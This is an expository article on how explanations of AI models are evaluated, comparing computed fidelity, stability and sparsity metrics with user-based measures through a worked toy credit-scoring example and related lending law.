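# Evaluating explanations of AI systems: computed metrics and measures taken from users

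## What can be measured about an explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that builds and tests explanations of AI systems. An explanation here is information a person receives about why a model produced an output, such as why a bank's software scored an applicant as a bad risk. People need explanations because many models, including deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, combine too many quantities for anyone to read the reasons for an output from the model itself.

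Researchers have produced many methods for generating explanations but much less agreement on how to tell a good one from a bad one. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025), the report of a research seminar, cites Timo Speith's count of nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI systems across 160 publications. There are broadly two kinds of measure. A computed metric is a score that a program calculates from the model, the data and the explanation, with no person involved. A user measure comes from the people who receive the explanation, either from what they report or from how they do on a test. Computed metrics commonly target fidelity, which many authors call faithfulness or correctness. It is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model's output. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and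 Vogt, 2024) traces the use of fidelity on rule-based models back to 1995.

### A toy credit model

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants for risk. Missed payments add 5 points, high debt adds 3, and less than a year in the current job adds 1. The lender refuses anyone with 6 points or more. One applicant has all three risk factors, so she scores 9 and the lender refuses her.

This model is small enough to understand without an explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation. The toy model is useful because anyone can check an explanation of it against the right answer, which is rarely possible with a real credit model.

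A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For this applicant it reads: missed payments 5, high debt 3, short time in the job 1. LIME and SHAP are common methods for producing such numbers, and both have model-agnostic forms, which need only a model's inputs and outputs and so work on any model. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP, showed that these and several other methods share one form. Each starts from a base value and adds one contribution for every feature that is present:

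g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₘzₘ

Here each z is 1 if its feature is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the base value, and each other φ is a feature's contribution. For the applicant, 9 = 0 + 5 + 3 + 1.

The zero is the score of an imaginary applicant with none of the three marks, and the 5, 3 and 1 are correct only relative to that applicant. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every method of this kind needs some such reference, whether or not its users know what it is. For a simple additive model like this one, SHAP multiplies each feature's weight by the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If one applicant in five has missed payments, nine in ten have high debt and one in ten has a new job, the average score is 3.8, and the contributions become 4 for missed payments, 0.3 for debt and 0.9 for the job. The average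 and the contributions still add up to 9, but the new job now contributes more than the debt, although the model is the same.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it for automated decisions, with the example of someone whom a lender turns down on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. The toy applicant has two counterfactuals worth giving:

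- Without the missed payments she would have scored 4 and got the loan.
- With low debt and more than a year in the job she would have scored 5 and got the loan.

Both counterfactuals are true. Wachter and colleagues describe the ideal counterfactual as the one that alters the input as little as possible, but which one that is depends on how the change is measured. Changing the missed payments alters fewer features (one against two), while changing the debt and the job is the smaller change in points (4 against 5). Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of measure open and suggest that several counterfactuals will often be more informative than one.

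The two kinds of explanation can also lead a reader to different conclusions about how much a factor matters. The attribution against the unmarked applicant ranks the job last, with a single point. But lowering the debt alone would leave the refused applicant on 6, which is still a refusal. If she cannot undo her missed payments, the job's single point therefore determines whether she can be approved.

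### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations into three levels by who takes part and how close the task is to the real one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal quantity as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. For example, one can remove the feature that the attribution ranks first and record how far the score falls. The score falls from 9 to 4 if the attribution ranks missed payments first, but only from 9 to 8 if it wrongly ranks the job first. Brevity can also be a proxy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, defined a good explanation as one that keeps both its complexity and its misfit to the model near the case at hand low. One option for measuring complexity is to count the features with a non-zero weight. Dropping the job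 from the toy attribution makes it shorter but introduces a one-point error. Using this count as a proxy assumes that a reader finds two numbers easier than three. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore thought functionally-grounded evaluation most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the proxy, though they also allowed it for immature methods and for cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

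Human-grounded evaluation gives people, often lay volunteers, a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict what the model will output for a given input (forward simulation), or say what would have to change to get a different output. In the toy case, a researcher could describe a new applicant with high debt and a new job and ask whether the lender will refuse. A volunteer who has seen only the numbers 5, 3 and 1 can work out the score, 4, but not the decision, because the attribution does not include the cut-off. Someone who has seen the counterfactual about missed payments already knows the decision.

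In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do the real task with and without explanations, as when loan officers decide actual applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim regarded success here as strong evidence because it tests what the system is for, and they wanted explanations written by people as a baseline. This kind of evaluation is also slow and expensive. In lending, Stumpf and colleagues note, nobody learns whether an applicant the lender refused would have repaid, so even on the real task the researcher can score only some of the decisions.

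The less demanding levels of evaluation are useful if their results carry over to the most demanding one. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which stand-ins suit which applications. Five years later, in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) still described how to design such simplified tasks as an open question.

### Whether people take part, and whether the result is a report or a score

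The three levels do not specify what the researcher measures. A human-grounded study can record an opinion, such as which of two explanations a volunteer prefers, or test whether the volunteer correctly predicts the model's output.

Reviews of the field often confuse where a measure comes from with whether it is objective. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, surveyed 100 articles on user studies and found that recent reviews widely divide evaluation into "objective" and "human-centered" kinds, which makes anything involving people sound subjective. Sokol and Vogt also list "objective" as another name for algorithmic metrics, although they split user-based metrics into subjective and objective. Stumpf and colleagues separate the two questions by labelling each criterion with both its source (model or human) and its type (objective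 or subjective). They label fidelity as model and objective, perceived understanding as human and subjective, and actual understanding as human and objective.

| Measure | Are people involved? | What does the researcher record? | In the toy case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | No | A scored result | How far the 9 falls when the top-ranked feature goes |
| Forward simulation | Yes | A scored result | Whether a volunteer predicts the next applicant's outcome correctly |
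| Satisfaction rating | Yes | A report | How satisfied the applicant says she is with the explanation |

Some user measures are subjective ratings, which users report, and others are performance tests, which have right answers. Someone who treats all user studies as opinion will discount forward simulation, even though the model's output supplies a right answer there, just as it does for the deletion score. Someone who has collected only ratings may believe they have tested understanding. Sokol and Vogt warn that an explanation can persuade people that they understand a system when they do not, and that ratings and test results can contradict each other.

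Stumpf and colleagues label stability, the consistency of explanations across similar cases, as both "model" and "human", because people may have to define or check what counts as similar.

### Who needs what from the explanation

A measure is useful only to the extent that it matches what somebody needs. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues, 2025) uses five stakeholder classes from earlier work: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. In the toy case, the loan officer is the user, the applicant is the affected party and the bank is the deployer. An auditor, from inside or outside the bank, does work similar to a regulator's. These stakeholders' needs can conflict. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) contrasts the formality and accountability that auditors and regulators need with the simplicity that end users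 look for.

Fidelity comes closest to covering the developer's needs. Suppose a coding mistake gave the short job 5 points and the missed payments 1. An attribution that still ranked missed payments first would lead the developer to look for the fault in the wrong place, and a fidelity score would show the attribution's error. Liao and colleagues asked 35 XAI experts to rate twelve criteria out of five for different uses, with loan evaluation among the scenarios. For improving a model, the experts rated faithfulness highest, at 4.61, followed by stability at 4.27.

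The auditor also needs fidelity, which the same experts rated highest for auditing, at 4.54. But an auditor's questions are about the whole system, such as whether the point for a new job falls mostly on young people, and even an accurate attribution for one applicant can't settle that. Stumpf and colleagues therefore ask that explanations cover many cases and that the auditor actually understand them, in addition to fidelity and stability. A program can average fidelity over thousands of applicants, but that average doesn't measure whether the auditor has understood the explanations or whether the pattern in them is unfair.

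The loan officer mainly needs to decide whether to follow the model's score of 9. The file might show that the missed payments date from a hospital stay, which the model has no feature for. An accurate attribution helps by showing how much of the score rests on those payments. But it would be just as accurate, and its fidelity score just as high, if the officer barely read it before approving the refusal, or if the lender's weights predicted default poorly. In the survey by Liao and colleagues, experts rated faithfulness third for decision support, at 4.14, behind interactivity (4.29) and the communication of uncertainty (4.26). With only 35 respondents, differences this small are weak evidence that one property matters more than another.

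For decision support, a second sample, of 32 people who owned financial assets, rated compactness last of the twelve criteria, at 2.84, and faithfulness at 4.31. This was surprising because Liao and colleagues had suggested that a layperson might trade some faithfulness for a shorter explanation. The ratings record what people think they would want and don't test what helps them decide.

Neither sample rated explanations for contesting a decision, a use that Liao and colleagues left off their list. This may be the applicant's main use for an explanation. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for her: to understand the decision, to have grounds for challenging it, and to learn what she could change to get a different result.

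The law treats these aims quite differently in two places. In the United States, *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rule on credit refusals, says the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. This requirement is close to a duty of fidelity, and a computed metric could check much of it.

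The European standard concerns what the applicant can do with the explanation. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Describing how different data would have led to a different result, which is roughly a counterfactual, may be appropriate, but handing over the algorithm alone is not enough. No explanation could have higher fidelity than the algorithm itself, so an explanation can have the highest possible fidelity and still fail this standard.

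Whether an explanation helps someone change a result depends partly on facts outside the model. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, observe that features do not correspond neatly to actions. For example, time in a job increases only by waiting, and moving to a better-paid job resets it. Suppose the applicant in the toy example learns that low debt and a year in the job would have got her the loan. She takes a better-paid job, clears the debt within months and applies again. The missed payments still add 5 and the new job adds 1, so she scores 6 and the lender refuses her again. The counterfactual described the model accurately throughout, so no fidelity score would have revealed the problem.

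## How computed metrics score an explanation

Most computed metrics for feature attributions change the input, rerun the model, and compare the new output with what the attribution implied. Others compare the explanation with a region known to matter, use the explanation alone, or rerun the explanation method after a change to the input or the model's weights. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, and many of these are variations on a few ideas.

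In the formulas, f(x) is the model's score for input x, φᵢ is the contribution the explanation assigns to feature i, and x[S→b] is x with the features in set S changed to baseline values b.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the deletion metric for image classifiers. A program ranks the features by their attributions, removes them one after another from the top, and records the model's score each time. If the ranking is right, the score falls early and the area under the curve is small. Write x(k) for the input after k removals and m for the number of features. As a share of the starting score, the area is:

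deletion = (1/m) · Σₖ ½[f(x(k−1)) + f(x(k))] / f(x), for k = 1 to m

Suppose that removing a feature in the toy credit model means the applicant loses that mark. The correct attribution (missed payments 5, high debt 3, new job 1) ranks missed payments first, and removing the features in that order lowers the score from 9 to 4, then 1, then 0. The midpoints of the three steps are 6.5, 2.5 and 0.5, which add up to 9.5. Dividing by 27 (three steps times nine points) gives an area of 0.35. The reverse order gives scores of 9, 8, 5 and 0 and an area of 0.65. A lower area is better, and a random order averages 0.5.

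Insertion instead starts from the baseline and restores the features from the top of the ranking down, and a large area is good. For the correct ranking, the toy score goes 0, 5, 8, 9, which gives an area of 0.65. In an additive model, the insertion area is always one minus the deletion area, so it adds no information. This relation can fail when the model's features interact. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion because its early steps stay close to the real input, whereas insertion begins from an arbitrary picture, such as a black one, that is far from the input being explained. It also notes that insertion tends to give better scores to attributions spread over many pixels.

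Both metrics can be used with any model, but they work best when the model outputs a score. If the bank returns only its decision, the correct order gives refused, approved, approved, approved, and the reverse gives refused, refused, approved, approved. These results still distinguish the two orders, but with much less detail than scores would.

Papers also use "deletion" for somewhat different quantities. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) measured how fast the uncertainty of credit and fraud risk models rises as features are removed, rather than how fast their scores fall.

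### What "removed" means

In the toy model, an obvious way to remove a mark is to set it to zero, since zero means that the applicant doesn't have the problem. Most features have no value that means absence. Every applicant has an age, and setting some of a photograph's pixels to zero adds black spots.

A common substitute is the average. Suppose the lender mostly serves people with poor payment records, so that 90% of its applicants have missed payments, 20% have high debt and 10% have a new job. Replacing each of the refused applicant's marks by the pool's average changes her score by:

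- missed payments: 5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5
- high debt: 3 × (1 − 0.2) = 2.4
- new job: 1 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.9

No real applicant can have a value of nine-tenths for a missed-payment record, but because the toy model only adds, using that value gives the same result as drawing replacement values from the pool and averaging. For the same model and applicant, the best deletion order is now debt, job, payments, with an area of 0.72. The order that was best before gets 0.80.

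SHAP values computed against this pool's average would be exactly 0.5, 2.4 and 0.9, which would give the best possible deletion area. Comparing two attribution methods that use different references may therefore mostly show which method's reference matches the metric's.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues list the main ways to represent an absent feature when computing SHAP values, and the same options are open to a metric:

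- a fixed reference, such as zero or the average
- random values from the feature's whole range
- values from real cases, drawn without regard to the features that stay
- values from real cases that resemble this one on the features that stay
- values from cases with a particular output, such as approved applicants

Drawing values from similar cases keeps realistic combinations together, but the distribution of those values is difficult to estimate when there are many features. Using a fixed reference takes little computation, but the results depend heavily on which one the researcher picks.

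Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that explanations of US credit refusals should use a reference close to the standard for approval. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than approving her, and it should show her where she fell short. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation compares an applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Wells Fargo researchers had proposed a procedure that permits such a reference, but their illustration used a much more favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of every predictor.

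This argument narrows the choice of reference but does not settle it. In the toy model, the approved applicant nearest the cut-off has only missed payments and scores 5. With her as the reference, removing missed payments, high debt and the new job changes the refused applicant's score by 0, 3 and 1 respectively, so the explanation does not mention the missed payments. Another approved applicant has high debt and a new job, and scores 4. With this second reference, the changes are 5, 0 and 0. Both references only just got the loan, yet they lead to opposite explanations of the refusal. They correspond to the two counterfactuals that were worth giving the refused applicant.

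### Testing the numbers as well as the order

The deletion score depends only on the order of the features by attribution, so attributions of 100, 2 and 1 would get the same 0.35 as the correct ones. Faithfulness correlation and infidelity also use the attribution values, and both are model-agnostic.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. The program picks many sets of features, all of the same size. For each set it adds up the attributions and records how far the score falls when those features go to their baseline values:

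faithfulness = corr over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x[S→b]) )

In the toy example, the attributions for the three pairs of features add up to 8, 6 and 4. Setting each pair to the baseline of zero lowers the score by the same amounts, so the correlation is 1. A real model has too many sets of features to try them all (16 features give 12,870 sets of eight), so the program tries a sample and estimates the correlation.

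Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with an average squared error. They draw a perturbation I, which is the amount to subtract from each feature, and compare the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that happens:

infidelity = average over I of [ I·φ − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) ]²

Here I·φ is the sum of each feature's change times its attribution. Lower infidelity is better. The table shows the three metrics for three attributions, using pairs for the correlation and removing one mark at a time for infidelity.

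| Attribution (payments, debt, job) | Deletion area | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1 (correct) | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 10, 6, 2 (doubled) | 0.35 | 1 | 11.7 |
| 1, 3, 5 (reversed) | 0.65 | −1 | 10.7 |

The doubled attribution gets a perfect score on two metrics and does slightly worse than the reversed one on the third. Whether the doubling matters depends on what the explanation claims. It makes no difference to a developer who only wants to know which feature to investigate first, but it misinforms an applicant who reads that her missed payments lowered her score by 10 points.

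Neither formula specifies which features to change together, which matters when features act jointly. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk by 4 units, but only when both are present. A record of delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each on its own. Fixing either credit history or credit use would lower the risk by 4, more than fixing any other feature. But a Shapley-based method like SHAP assigns 2 units to each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the credit-use figure was a recording error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Changing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so neither appears to matter.

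Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular methods are each the best possible explanation, as measured by infidelity, for some choice of perturbation. The plain gradient (the rate at which the model's output changes as each feature changes) is optimal when the perturbations are tiny changes to single features. A method that sets single features to zero is optimal when the perturbations do the same. Shapley values are optimal when the perturbed groups of features are drawn with the weights from the Shapley formula. Infidelity scores should therefore be interpreted with care, because the researcher's choice of perturbation largely determines which method scores best.

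### Inputs unlike the training data

Changing some features and leaving the rest can produce inputs that never occur, such as an applicant aged 22 with 25 years in the same job. The toy model would still score this applicant sensibly because it only adds up points. Nothing ensures that a model that learned from data would do the same, so its score may fall because the input is unrealistic rather than because the changed features are important.

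Petsiuk and colleagues had this problem with images. An oval patch pasted onto a plain background may lead the classifier to report a balloon, so they started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges to mislead the model. For deletion they used constant patches, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network can lose because altered images differ from those it was trained on. Their network correctly classified 76.68% of ordinary test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images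 was therefore still in the remaining 10% of pixels, and most of the original drop came from showing the network a kind of image it had not trained on.

Their answer was remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It works as follows:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images.
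4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and repeat for larger shares.

If an attribution method is good, removing the features it ranks highest should make a model's accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues checked this test on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. They used the worst possible ranking, which removes the twelve uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as though the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. When they applied the retraining procedure to real photographs, several widely used methods did no better than picking pixels at random.

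ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repeats, which took 120 training runs, and used a dataset of small images because ImageNet was infeasible. ROAR works with any type of model, but it isn't strictly model-agnostic because it requires the training data and the means to train replacements, and an outside auditor usually has neither.

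Retraining also changes what is being measured, since the retrained model is not the one that made the decision. *GANMEX* (2020) observes that the result reflects which features matter in the dataset more than which matter to the particular model. Suppose the toy lender also recorded letters from debt collectors, which nearly always accompany missed payments, but gave them no points. A model retrained without missed payments would learn to use the letters and lose little accuracy, so missed payments would appear unimportant even though they account for five of the nine points. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged the problem of redundant features and recommended testing many removal levels, so that a sharp drop in accuracy appears once the last redundant feature is removed.

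Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another difficulty: the shape of the hole can reveal the answer. Suppose a classifier reports whether an object is on the left or right of a picture. A correct attribution marks the object, and removing it leaves a hole on the same side. The retrained model learns to infer the side from the hole, so its accuracy stays high and the correct attribution scores badly. Their alternative, ROAD, fills the hole with noisy estimates based on the surrounding pixels, so that the model cannot easily detect where it was. With ROAD, retraining made little difference to the results, and skipping it reduced computation by up to 99%.

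ROAD needs less computation than ROAR and reduces the leak, but the two share another weakness. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, though some of the improvements were small. This is probably because blurring the map causes pixels to be removed in solid blocks, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, erasing a random rectangle covering half the image, chosen without any information about the model, reduced accuracy after retraining to 28%, compared with 71% for the same number of random pixels. When one method produces smoother maps than another, a better ROAR or ROAD result is therefore weak evidence of higher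 fidelity.

### Overlap with a region known to matter

One can avoid altering the input by comparing the explanation with a region that somebody has marked as relevant. In the pointing game, which Petsiuk and colleagues also used, the program takes the single most important pixel and checks whether it lies inside a box that people drew around the object:

accuracy = hits / (hits + misses)

Intersection over union compares the whole area the explanation highlights, A, with the marked region, B. It divides the size of their overlap by the total area they cover, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. A value of 1 means the areas coincide. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports both measures alongside ROAD, using object outlines from a segmentation program as well as ImageNet's boxes.

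A weakness of these measures is that they don't involve the model once the explanation exists. Petsiuk and colleagues used the pointing game only for completeness and explained why it cannot test correctness. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass around them, an accurate explanation would highlight the grass and count as a miss, while one that wrongly highlighted the cow would count as a hit.

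Overlap is a much better test when the researcher designs the task so that the relevant region is known. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. A model that does well on such images must be using that object, so an explanation that highlights the other one is wrong. However, the result applies to an artificial task, and a method may do worse on a real one.

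### Stability and sparsity

Stability metrics measure how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues take the largest change within a distance r of the input, where Φ(x) is the whole list of attributions for x:

max-sensitivity = max of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

A lower max-sensitivity is better. Bhatt and colleagues compare x only with real cases that get the same output, and they also define an average version of the metric. We can compare the toy applicant with people who differ from her in one mark and whom the lender also refuses. Someone without the new job has the attribution 5, 3, 0, which is a distance of 1 from hers. Someone without the high debt has 5, 0, 1, which is a distance of 3. Her max-sensitivity is therefore 3, although all three explanations are correct.

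If the lender sends every applicant the same letter, listing missed payments at 5, debt at 3 and job at 1 regardless of their file, the explanation's sensitivity is zero, the best possible value. Yeh and colleagues prove that a constant, uninformative explanation always has optimal sensitivity, so they treat low sensitivity as desirable only if fidelity does not suffer. In their experiments, moderate smoothing improved both sensitivity and fidelity in most cases.

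Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's output, which makes the metric less unfair to correct explanations. The ratio is then about 1 for both of the applicant's neighbours, because their attributions differ from hers by exactly as much as their scores do, but it is still zero for the constant letter.

All of these are model-agnostic if the explanation method is, since the program only has to run that method again on nearby inputs.

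Sparsity metrics reward an explanation for concentrating on few features. Bhatt and colleagues turn each attribution into a share of the total, pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ|φⱼ|, and compute the entropy of the shares:

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy of the attribution shares is zero when one feature has all the attribution and largest when all features have equal shares. In the toy example, the shares are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, which gives an entropy of 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.10. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues use a simpler measure, the sum of the absolute attributions divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. For three features it ranges from 1 to √3, and in the toy example it is 1.52.

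Neither formula includes the model f, so the scores don't depend on what the model does, and a false explanation can score well. An attribution that gave all the weight to the new job would have perfect sparsity even if the model ignored that feature.

### Metrics for counterfactuals

Metrics for counterfactual explanations concern the changed input, x′. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, give the standard definitions:

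- Validity: the model gives x′ the desired output.
- Sparsity: the number of features in which x and x′ differ.
- Proximity: the total size of the changes, Σ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.
- Closeness to the data: the average distance from x′ to its k nearest training cases, with k = 5 in their study.

Lower scores are better on every metric except validity. To apply the metrics to the toy applicant, we can imagine 1,000 past applicants with the same frequencies as before (90% missed payments, 20% high debt, 10% new job) and assume that the three marks occur independently. About two of them have high debt and a new job but no missed payments, as she would without her missed payments. About 648 have only missed payments, as she would if she cleared her debt and stayed in her job.

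| | Without the missed payments | With low debt and over a year in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 4 | 5 |
| Validity | valid | valid |
| Sparsity | 1 | 2 |
| Proximity | 1 | 2 |
| Closeness to the data | 0.6 | 0 |

The counterfactual about missed payments changes less, but it describes a kind of person the lender has hardly ever seen. The model's output for such a person is based on little evidence, and a reader may find the case far-fetched. None of the four numbers measures whether the applicant can make the change.

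Proximity equals sparsity here only because every feature is either 0 or 1. With real amounts, clearing £8,000 of debt would count as 8,000 and staying a year in a job as 12 if measured in months, so the result depends on the units. Liedeker and colleagues rescaled their numerical features to a common range from −1 to 1. Wachter and colleagues left the choice of distance open, and rescaling is one convention for making that choice. It does not establish which change is really smaller.

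Checking validity takes a single run of the model, and computing sparsity and proximity takes none, so all three metrics are model-agnostic. Closeness requires the training data, which a bank may not share. Validity also helps judge the program that generates the counterfactuals. The generator in the study found a valid one for 755 of 1,625 mushrooms that a model had classified as edible or poisonous, and for 25 of 60 patients in a heart-disease dataset. The other three metrics describe only the counterfactuals the generator found, so a generator that fails on difficult cases can score better on them than one that succeeds.

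### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that requires access to the model's weights. They replaced the learned weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. After each layer, they generated the explanation again and compared it with the original, for instance by the rank correlation between the two maps. An explanation that depends on what the network has learned should change a great deal.

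The pictures from plain gradients and from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed when the network was randomized. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gave almost the same picture for the randomized network as for the trained one. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, although the positive and negative signs no longer matched. Adebayo and colleagues also showed that a simple edge detector, which has no access to the model, produces pictures much like those of some explanation methods.

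The toy version of the test replaces the points 5, 3 and 1 with, say, 2, 1 and 6. A method that still reports 5, 3 and 1 fails. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because a method can pass and still be wrong. A method that always listed the points in reverse would pass because its report would change with the weights, from 1, 3, 5 to 6, 1, 2, but both reports would be wrong.

Anyone who can submit applications and see the scores can compute a deletion curve. The randomisation test also requires the ability to overwrite the network's weights, so it suits developers and auditors with full access. It tests an explanation method on a given network rather than the explanation one applicant received.

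The test's results also depend on the task and the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* found that Guided Backpropagation passed on the images with two objects, and found no reason in this kind of test to prefer plain gradients. This weakens the general verdict against Guided Backpropagation, but not the observation that its output hardly depended on the weights for ordinary photographs. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new type of image model, again comparing the maps by rank correlation.

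### Finding explanations that are wrong about the model

The main strength of computed metrics is that they can expose an explanation that looks right but is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging saliency maps by eye can mislead, because a method that ignores the model may still produce a plausible map. Dembinsky and colleagues add that when an explanation looks odd, people cannot reliably tell whether the explanation or the model is at fault.

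The coding mistake described earlier gave the new job 5 points and the missed payments 1, and the applicant still scores 9. An explanation that lists missed payments 1, debt 3, job 5 is therefore true, and one that lists missed payments 5, debt 3, job 1 is false. A loan officer would probably prefer the false one, because it matches what she knows about lending, and might well give the true one a poor rating. Removing the marks in the false explanation's order takes the score to 8, 5 and 0, an area of 0.65, which is worse than the average for a random order. The true explanation gets 0.35. The check takes four runs of the model per ranking, gives the same answer every time for a fixed baseline, and can be repeated for every applicant on file with little computation.

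## Why benchmarks rank the same methods differently

A benchmark of explanation methods applies many metrics to many methods. The researcher fixes the models and data, has each method explain the same outputs, scores every explanation on every metric, and ranks the methods by their average scores. Researchers can compare ranks across metrics even when the scores have different units.

The three attributions for the toy credit applicant form a small benchmark. No attribution scored better than the correct one, but deletion ranked the doubled one above the reversed one, and infidelity ranked it below. Entropy gives all three the same score because each divides its total into the same three shares. With a real model, the correct attribution is usually unknown, so metrics only roughly indicate how methods compare, as *XAI-Units* (2025) points out.

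Dembinsky and colleagues counted the metrics in three software tools for such comparisons: OpenXAI (2022) had 11, for the fidelity and stability of attributions; Quantus (2023) had 27, in six categories; and M4 (2023) had six, all for fidelity. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) took two fidelity metrics from Quantus.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) applied 20 metrics to 17 explanation methods on images, 3D scans and point clouds. They tested whether metrics for the same property gave a method more similar ranks than chance would. For three methods, including a version of SHAP, the metrics agreed in a large majority of cases. For four others, including occlusion (which covers parts of the input and records how the output changes), they agreed in about 27% of cases. The amount of disagreement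 varied little with the model or dataset.

### Which metrics agree

*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 explanation methods on four models that classify documents, label the words in them or answer questions about them. It used eight datasets and 17 metrics, and measured how closely the fidelity metrics agreed in ranking the methods.

| Fidelity metric | Agreement with the other fidelity metrics |
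|---|---|
| Two measures based on deletion curves, sufficiency, faithfulness correlation, faithfulness estimate | Strong within this group |
| Sensitivity-n | Moderate, with correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 |
| Monotonicity correlation | Weak, and only with faithfulness estimate |
| Infidelity, monotonicity | None |

Sufficiency measures how little the score changes when only the top-ranked features remain. The faithfulness estimate compares attributions with the effects of changing features, and sensitivity-n makes the same comparison for feature sets of a given size.

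The two metrics in the bottom row barely distinguished the methods, rather than favouring a different set of them. Monotonicity is a yes-or-no test, and a little noise is enough to make an explanation fail it, so most explanations scored zero. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to every method except two based on the model's attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues judged both metrics unsuitable for their setting.

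The strong agreement in the top row may come partly from a shared set-up. The metrics used the same baselines and the same groups of features as the explanation methods, except that infidelity added random noise instead. This may also explain part of the lead of occlusion, the most reliable method overall, because it replaces features with the baseline and records the change in output, and several of the fidelity metrics do almost the same thing.

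Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured fidelity by adding up the feature effects that an explanation reports and testing how well the total reproduced the model's predictions on new cases. They compared the rankings this gave four methods with those from five established metrics, using tabular data rather than documents. The average rank correlation was 0.45 for faithfulness correlation and 0.43 for infidelity, but 0.04 for max-sensitivity, a stability metric, and 0.01 or less for two measures of sparsity. We would expect this pattern if fidelity, stability and sparsity are separate properties, and if fidelity metrics overlap without being interchangeable. Infidelity was also more informative here than on documents, so findings about a metric may not carry over to other kinds of data.

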